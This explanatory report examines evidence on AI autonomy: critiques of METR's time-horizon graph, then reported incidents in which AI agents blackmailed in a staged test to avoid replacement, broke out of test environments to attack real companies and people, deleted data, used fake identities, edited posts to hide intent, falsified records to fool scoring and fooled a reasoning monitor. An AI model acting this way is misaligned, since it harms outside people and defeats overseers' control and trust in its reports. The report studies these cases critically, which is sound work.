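Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, listed many of the graph's limits in a note METR published in January 2026. He still believed in the core results, but thought many people overstated how precise the measurements were and drew conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. His colleague Sydney Von Arx told Grace Huckins of *MIT Technology Review* that people were "reading too much into the graph", for an article titled *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*. The journalist Derek Thompson used her remark to introduce his own list of myths about the graph.

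The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. The most common mistake is to think that a model with a 12-hour horizon can work alone for 12 hours. Kwa's note begins by rejecting this: "Time horizon is not the length of time AIs can work independently." Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a 12-hour task in only a few hours. An agent could also work for days on a thousand separate one-hour maths problems without having a long horizon, because METR would count that as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

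Aigazine similarly misread the error bars, which show how unsure METR was about a single number. It wrote that the range of six to 98 hours showed "how variable sustained AI work can be". For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

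People also apply the figure to work that METR did not test. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an early critique in cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter, objected that social media posts presented a result about software as one about tasks in general, a claim METR's paper never made. METR's later work supports this criticism. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and operating a computer. Kwa put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

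Even within software, the length of a task depends on who does it. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make repairs to its code as the people who maintained it, and that agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. A task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes. A company that multiplies a model's horizon by its engineers' hourly pay will therefore overestimate what the model can save.

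A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may always succeed at some and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would therefore help on only about a third of these tasks and could raise the overall success rate to about two-thirds at most, whereas ten attempts would almost guarantee a success on any task if each attempt were a separate coin toss.

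Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how the output is used. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, also in Marcus's newsletter, argues that 50% is transformative for a researcher who can keep the good results and discard the rest, but disastrous for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Kwa agrees that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR can't calculate 99% horizons because it would need about 300 varied tasks of each length, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

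For similar reasons, doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the share of work that people can hand over to it. A more capable agent may need help half as often, but its mistakes will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

### Why the line does not give a date for general AI

The graph only shows hours of software work, and nobody has established how many hours would amount to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. This makes it hard to extend the graph's straight line to a date for AGI. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, read the new data as tenfold growth a year and took this pace to suggest a median of three years until AGI, though it expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

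A forecast about the graph itself is more defensible. Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The date depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon must double 3.8 more times, which would take until about April 2028 at 207 days per doubling, or until June 2027 at 129 days. The uncertainty is much greater if the trend itself speeds up. Kwa notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing a single assumption about how the growth rate changes can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

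Cotra's forecasts show how hard the graph is to predict, even for an insider. In January 2026 her median guess for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of about 15 to 40 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours weeks later, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. The November figure of a work week, roughly 40 hours, is at the top of her first range and well below her second guess, insofar as the old and new task sets are comparable.

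*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) handles the same data more carefully. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours, gives date ranges for when the line would reach a workweek or a work year, and says these dates hold only if the trend continues. It also warns that the ranges don't include the uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

### A flawed scale can still show a trend

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, made the more basic objection in *MIT Technology Review* that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. Copying out a thousand addresses, for example, is slow but easy. If human time were a poor guide to difficulty, the graph's vertical axis would mean very little.

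Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, but Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data. Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the models. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though the two steps look the same size on the graph.

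So Raji's objection holds for part of the scale. It also holds for some other kinds of work, such as understanding videos, where METR found little connection between how long a task takes people and whether models succeed at it. But Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's estimates. METR's line may therefore track real ability even where its hours are misleading.

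Large errors in METR's estimates of task length can also leave the long-run trend almost unchanged. The rise from two seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings. If METR had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, the true rise would be from one second to 55 minutes, which is still 11.7 doublings. If METR had overestimated only the long tasks, by a factor of three, the true rise would be 1.6 doublings smaller and the doubling time about 16% longer.

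*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) is a more thorough reanalysis with a similar result. Allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version, though a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to faster people, which could change the doubling time too.

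Such errors affect claims about recent acceleration much more. The rise from 110 minutes to 12 hours is only 2.7 doublings, so the same threefold error on long tasks would remove more than half of them. Most of the longer tasks had no measured human times, a weakness Kwa acknowledged in January. The graph is strong evidence of rapid progress since 2019, but weaker evidence that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to under four.

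It is also unclear whether the trend carries over to ordinary work. In Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objected to the suggestion, common in posts about the graph, that AI might soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. He pointed out that no model had succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messiest half of METR's tasks, those with features such as unclear goals or changing conditions. Kwa and colleagues had also found that models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But success was rising at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, and agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole.

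Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from real work inside companies to calculate time horizons at an 80% success rate. He got about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI, and said that estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer, which implies between six and nine hours. Those estimates came from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's own measurements. Naam's numbers are a good reason not to treat such conversions as forecasts of office work, but they don't show that METR mismeasured performance on its own tasks.

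Real requests can also be vague or impossible, which lowers an 80% horizon especially. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, no model could reach 80% at any length. Such requests would make the horizons at OpenAI and Google look too short, but they alone wouldn't explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. Four months of data from one company are too little to establish a trend, but they are more direct evidence about everyday research work than METR's comparison of messy and tidy tasks, which included only tasks that software could score.

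## Do AI agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for?

Tests of replication, research and long tasks measure what AI agents can do when told to. Whether agents do harm unasked is a separate question, about their propensity. Until 2026, most public evidence on propensity came from staged tests, which the press often reported as real events.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic described the best-known of these tests in May 2025, in its system card for Claude Opus 4. The model played an assistant at an invented company. It read emails saying that another model would soon replace it, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Anthropic told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, and designed the scenario to leave it few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement. When the emails said that the new model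 shared its values, Claude still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

TechCrunch wrote in its headline that the model "turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". That wording describes a habit and implies that engineers had actually tried to take the model offline. The engineer, the affair and the company were fictional, as the article itself explained.

The following month Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found blackmail rates as high as 96%. In one version, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where its written reasoning treated the situation as real, but in under 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. Anthropic said it had not seen this behaviour in real use. In 2025 it would have been fair to say that many models resort to blackmail in a situation designed to elicit it.

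*Lessons from a Chimp*, a July 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A model is scheming when it secretly pursues goals that its developers don't share.

The researchers who taught apes to sign had relied heavily on anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her trainers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may have signed for the water and the bird separately. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later studied films of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that much of his signing copied what his teachers had just signed.

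Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in the AI studies. Researchers highlighted a few striking transcripts, often without a control condition to compare them with. A control for the blackmail test would keep the emails about the affair but drop the threat of replacement. If the model blackmailed the engineer just as often, self-preservation could not be the reason. Summerfield and colleagues also objected to mentalistic wording, such as saying that a model "pretends" or "wants" something, because it assumes what the experiment is supposed to show. The field also had no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. They wanted better evidence, but did not claim that models can't scheme.

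In July 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and people during ordinary capability tests. The testers were measuring how well the agents could hack, and nobody had planted a temptation to see whether they would misbehave. These attacks made it untenable to claim, as sceptics often had, that AI systems misbehave only when researchers set them up to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible for what followed was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had not intended to release. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents involved ran on that model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

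The instructions told each agent to break into a practice program using one particular flaw, and said that any other approach would fail. In an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, that flaw did not allow a break-in, so the task was impossible as written. The exercise's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. They had a general method of cheating within four hours, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the Redwood Research summary by one of the investigators. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, so they spent days looking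 for ways to fool it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and reached private code and database records there.

They were wrong about the scoring. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first night and passed.

METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the attack's busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the scoring worked, and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scoring was the main motive for around 60%. These counts come from an AI classifier that METR did not have time to check closely.

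The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server", and another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part in what it called malicious activity, and another stopped a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it counted as social engineering (tricking people into helping). METR's scan found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

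No person asked for the attack, but some agents assigned work on it to others. A quarter of the 100 agents gave a direct assignment or division of labour as a reason for joining. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the models had been trained to work with other agents in some cases, which may explain why they complied so readily.

The agents also tampered with evidence. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified records of what an agent had done, all of them small and obvious tests. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring system, and only rarely people. This is one of METR's less certain findings, because the transcripts were so long that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that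 the model had lied.

OpenAI had deliberately switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. METR thinks they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was outside the agreed scope. The scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

A commentator could summarise these events with very different percentages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined the attack. But 700 agents out of at least 20,000 is 3.5% or less. The first figure shows how agents behaved after meeting others that were cheating, while the second also counts the many agents that never found the board. Neither figure measures how likely an agent doing office work is to attack somebody.

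### Four incidents at Anthropic

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases, among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August and published a longer assessment of the models' behaviour in September.

All the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Their instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The instructions also didn't specify which systems the models were allowed to attack.

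What the models added differed from case to case, as Anthropic describes:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had a similar name to its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
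- An internal research model broke into several outside accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

In July Anthropic had called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that everything around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that account, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Summerfield and colleagues had warned against assuming that a model's words reveal what it thinks. People usually use this warning to challenge alarming claims, but it also applies to Anthropic's reassuring account, which relied on what the models wrote.

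Anthropic changed its mind because it ran the kind of controlled comparison that the 2025 critics had asked for. It restarted Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that had no task to finish, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

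Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue, and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The other models responded differently to the same treatment. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. When Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop looks less impressive than it did in July.

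The models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions. Anthropic says the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents the company studied in depth. Another kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from the reasoning that nothing was real.

The first three incidents occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a test, using an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Most of the 141,006 runs never put a model in that situation, so the lower rate is weak evidence of what a model will do in it. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did harm in about 30% of runs of the rebuilt test.

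### The UK incident and its replay

AISI, the UK institute that published *Lessons from a Chimp*, had its own incident in late July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, which AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one of them to accept the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

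AISI had told the agents to solve the exercise, and had neither told them to deceive anybody nor forbidden it. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Nobody was watching the runs live. Some of the instructions also contained an error that made the exercise look unsolvable by permitted means. This resembles the impossible tasks in ExploitGym and the blackmail scenario, where Anthropic had deliberately removed the other options. But AISI notes that agents broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

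Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The tenth was one of 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind.

In October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of what Mythos 5 had done. AISI (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation. Telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the exercise did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical paper on the replay, that the model often argued, with invalid reasoning, that the people it targeted were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would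 harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

The target in the replay was simulated, so a model that disbelieved the warning was right. The unchanged attack rate could mean that Mythos 5 was indifferent to harming a real person, or that it recognized that the target was simulated. The answers to direct questions are evidence against the second explanation, but not decisive, since a model may answer a question differently from how it reasons in the middle of a task. In the incident itself the maintainer was real, but AISI could not tell how far the model had understood that.

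Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". SecurityWeek's headline on the two investigations, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026), slightly overstates the evidence, because "ignored" implies that the model knew of the harm. It is still closer to the October findings than the earlier view that the model had simply been confused.

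Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay and said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

The earlier evidence doesn't settle this, because believing it is in a test can make a model behave better or worse. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less when it said it was being tested, as if its conduct were being graded. In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, as if their actions there had no consequences. For this reason Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

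### "Escaped", "went rogue", "misconfigured"

Whether an agent "escaped" depends on the incident. At OpenAI, agents got out of sealed environments they were supposed to stay in. At Anthropic, the way out was open by accident, while AISI had opened it on purpose and wrote that "this was not a case of a model escaping". No model in these accounts copied its own weights to an outside computer, which is what many readers would understand by an escaped AI. That behavior belongs with the self-replication tests.

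The blogger Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, wrote on 22 July that the model had broken out and attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to its test. The Decoder, citing OpenAI, gave the same motive. This was a fair reading of what was public at the time. A month later, METR found that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, although many were after solutions too. Both accounts involve cheating on a test, but an agent that steals answers has an obvious use for them, whereas METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to come across something useful.

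TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue", and Dunton (2026) used the same phrase about the UK incident in the *Civil Service World* article *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The phrase fits if it means going beyond one's instructions, but many readers will take it to mean that the models had turned against their makers or were pursuing their own plans. Neither investigation found that. According to AISI, the agent was trying to complete the task it had been set.

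Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* uses a more precise word, since nobody had prompted the agents to attack real people. But readers also need to know that somebody had prompted them to hack something. An agent that has spent ten hours trying to break into a machine on instruction is very different from a chatbot that starts hacking during an unrelated conversation. AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

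Others played the incidents down. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asked in its headline whether the disclosure was a "real worry or marketing", and pointed out that neither company's agents would have hacked anything without prompting. The agents were prompted to carry out the exercises, but not to attack the targets they chose. A later Constellation Research article, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*, argued that models "don't necessarily go rogue on their own" but can easily be set up to attack. AISI accepts that its choices helped make the behaviour possible, but "set up" overstates its role, since it had not intended or expected any attack on outsiders.

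The most substantial dismissal came from Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he repeated a point he had made about OpenAI, that this was more a story about containment than about an attacker. He wrote this the day after Anthropic's first disclosure, when Anthropic itself blamed operational failures, so he was not understating the evidence he had. He was also right about the remedy. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

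Poor containment explains how the agents could reach real targets, but not why only some models attacked them. The other five models in AISI's exercise also had internet access, and none attacked outsiders in their 44 combined runs. At Mythos 5's rate, about nine of those runs would have included such an attack. Some of the five may have been less capable, but that can't easily explain the difference in Anthropic's rebuilt test, where Mythos 5 did harm in about 80% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anyone who still called the incidents mere misconfiguration after September was ignoring these comparisons.

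### Agents inside the companies

All these incidents took place in hacking tests. Most of the agents that AI companies use internally do other work, such as writing code and running experiments, often with broad permissions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether those agents could get out of their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them.

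METR concluded that agents at these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes this as a set of agents that run autonomously without the knowledge of the people in charge. For example, an agent with access to a company's computers might start more agents there and hide them. This would be easier than replicating across the internet, since the hardware and the model are already in place.

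METR did not report that such a deployment had happened, and did not think one would last. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in a campaign newsletter, says the agents lacked the strategic judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation, and could not have taken over anything. It also quotes METR's warning that agents' means, motive and opportunity "could all significantly increase" within months.

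The podcaster Robert Wiblin dropped most of this caution in an introduction to an interview. He wrote that AI models "now have the means, the motive, and the opportunity" to start rogue deployments at all four companies, "in pursuit of their own independent goals". Leaving out "plausibly" turns a judgement about what might be possible into a statement of fact. A "motive" could also be just a strong tendency to finish a task by any means, rather than a goal of the model's own. Investigators later saw this tendency in the July incidents.

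Those incidents made the finding about ability more credible, and in this respect METR's warning in May was, if anything, too mild. Agents in training at OpenAI had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and in late June one of them gained administrator control of an internal software store. The company began a security investigation on 5 July, after heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage. It wiped the store and, two days later, restarted its experiments. Within about a day, the agents were exchanging messages again.

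The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence that agents could keep a rogue deployment going. OpenAI had started all the agents itself, for a test. Early on 12 July a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment, including every main coordinator METR had identified, and most of the activity ended. METR thinks an outside process probably shut them down.

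## Why do informed people misjudge AI autonomy in both directions?

Many of the mistaken claims about replication, research and rogue agents came from people who follow AI closely. Forecasts are the best way to measure how far such people go wrong, because anyone can later check a forecast's number and date against events. Past forecasts have erred in both directions, depending largely on the question.

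### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity's survival. The entrants included experts in the relevant fields and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting political events. They underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters most of all. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Soon after one survey of the institute's newer expert panel closed, GPT-5.2 solved 33% of a set of difficult programming problems, which was also more than the panel had expected.

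Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, and mostly only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, slightly. Todd had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he had a position to defend, but he judged his own forecasts too slow. The 18 months include the period in which METR found progress speeding up at Anthropic, so forecasts that simply extended the earlier trend would have tended to be too low.

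Specialists made this mistake about research acceleration too. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule of thumb Kwa used to estimate research speedups, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. METR estimated about 2 times. If Greenblatt meant AI's own contribution, the top of his range may still prove right, because the part of the speedup that METR attributed to AI comes to about 1.7 times and could be as low as 1.2. METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration either.

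### Forecasts that were too fast

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Two of them checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so developments that the scenario places a year apart would take about 18 months. They preferred to average by category, but counting every prediction equally gives 75%. In July they revised the main figure to about 75% because they had more data.

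In November, however, Mowshowitz wrote that METR's doubling put research acceleration several months ahead of the scenario. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since general progress can lag behind a forecast while AI's contribution to research at one company runs ahead of it.

Bolder predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as missed. Three of the misses were about 2025: Dario Amodei of Anthropic had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that agents would join the workforce. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and pass-or-fail grading treats a forecast that is a few months early like one that is decades early. Claude's share of the code merged at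 Anthropic passed 80% in 2026, so Amodei's prediction was too early and too broad but right about the direction. Todd suggests that when AI company leaders expect something within six months, it usually takes six to 18 months.

A single survey can contain both kinds of error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, expected 2025 to end:

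| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| Hacking-contest tasks | 62% | 82% | too low |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too low |
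| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | too high |

Half of these people expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, yet they underestimated hacking and revenue. They were about as accurate as the rest.

An older result suggests that the type of question matters more than the forecaster's general outlook. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports no overall bias in the pooled forecasts from a contest on a public forecasting site. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

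Most of these questions measure skill on tests, not autonomy. Epoch AI warns that the research tasks in its table are "clean", with quick feedback and little happening in parallel, and that a high score doesn't show that AI can automate research. The record therefore gives good reason to expect models to pass the next test sooner than most experts think, but weaker reason to expect them to work without people sooner.

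### What the public believes

In August 2026 Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current job by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

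The survey listed eight tasks, from everyday emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI could do each as well as a skilled expert. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, staff and the public gave similar answers about what AI could do now. They disagreed mainly about the next four years, and nobody can yet say which group is right.

The 39% also excludes people who answered "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of respondents depending on the question. Including them would lower it to between 31% and 34%. Staff couldn't choose "don't know", though they could skip questions. When the polling company surveyed a new sample of the public in September, the figure had risen from 39% to 44%.

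Sacher and colleagues found that differences in people's own experience may explain the gap. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Staff work with the newest models every day, and many write code, which suits AI well. Other workers may later have the same experience, or the staff may be generalising from jobs that are unusually well suited to AI.

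Anthropic's late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans asked directly about AI's present abilities, and 75% rated AI as good as or better than humans at research, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. Many respondents may have understood "research" as looking things up, so the result doesn't show that they believed AI could run a laboratory.

Knowledge of how the systems work is patchier. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, in which 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. The correct option, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned, was chosen by 28%. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Someone who pictures a database has little reason to expect the same technology to plan a break-in, and may dismiss a true report that it did.

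People's hopes and fears about AI don't reveal how autonomous they think it is. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent* reports that in Anthropic's late-2025 survey, 64% feared that AI would cost people their jobs and 48% hoped it would cure serious diseases. A person can fear losing a job even to a system that needs constant supervision, if that system lets a firm employ fewer people.

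### How claims outgrow the evidence

Errors in both directions often begin when people use the word "AI" for very different systems. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts the systems studied in recent, highly cited papers on AI in government into five types, from hand-coded rules to agents. In 41% of the papers, the conclusions were more general than the system studied could support, and 31% of the papers cited one type of system as their motivation and then studied another. One paper, for example, opens with the dangers of opaque risk scores and then examines a calculator that follows written rules. A summary that calls both this calculator and agents "AI" can mislead readers into taking a finding about the calculator as evidence that agents are dangerous or that they are safe.

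People also mistake capability for propensity, partly because the two usually go together in humans. Someone who picks a stranger's lock has the skill and has chosen to use it, whereas an AI agent that picks a lock on instruction has shown only the skill and a readiness to obey. The first Fudan paper on replication made this mistake when it warned that AI systems could "form an AI species". It based the warning on models that had copied themselves because the researchers told them to.

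People also tend to remember a study's best result. Coverage of Palisade's replication experiments led with Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate. The median success rate across the eight models in the main comparison was about 11%, counting runs in which a model refused. That median includes older models, so it would be a bad guide to the newest ones. But a reader who knows only the 81% figure will expect too much of the other models.

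Experts can leave out conditions even when they summarise their own work. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that the full report told "a very different story from the summary". The date did not look too early by July, when the institute had announced that AI agents were probably level with skilled human forecasters on the test. The objection could still be right, because a summary can misreport what people believed and still be close to what happens.

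The Forecasting Research Institute had also made a more technical mistake in the first report from its expert panel. One question asked panel members to predict how others would judge the pace of AI progress, but the report presented the answers as ordinary probabilities, which can be very different. If every member expects a quarter of the panel to call progress rapid, they may all be certain that most of the panel won't. The institute corrected the report after critics pointed out the error, according to the discussion below its *Introducing LEAP*.

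Commentators can gain attention and money by making early claims. Altman's company sells agents, so his forecast that they would join the workforce in 2025 also advertised them. Nobody outside the company can show that sales shaped the forecast. But an executive who predicts too much too soon gets publicity immediately, while any correction comes a year later. Campaigners and newsletter writers who make their living by raising the alarm have a similar incentive.

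### How evidence gets discounted

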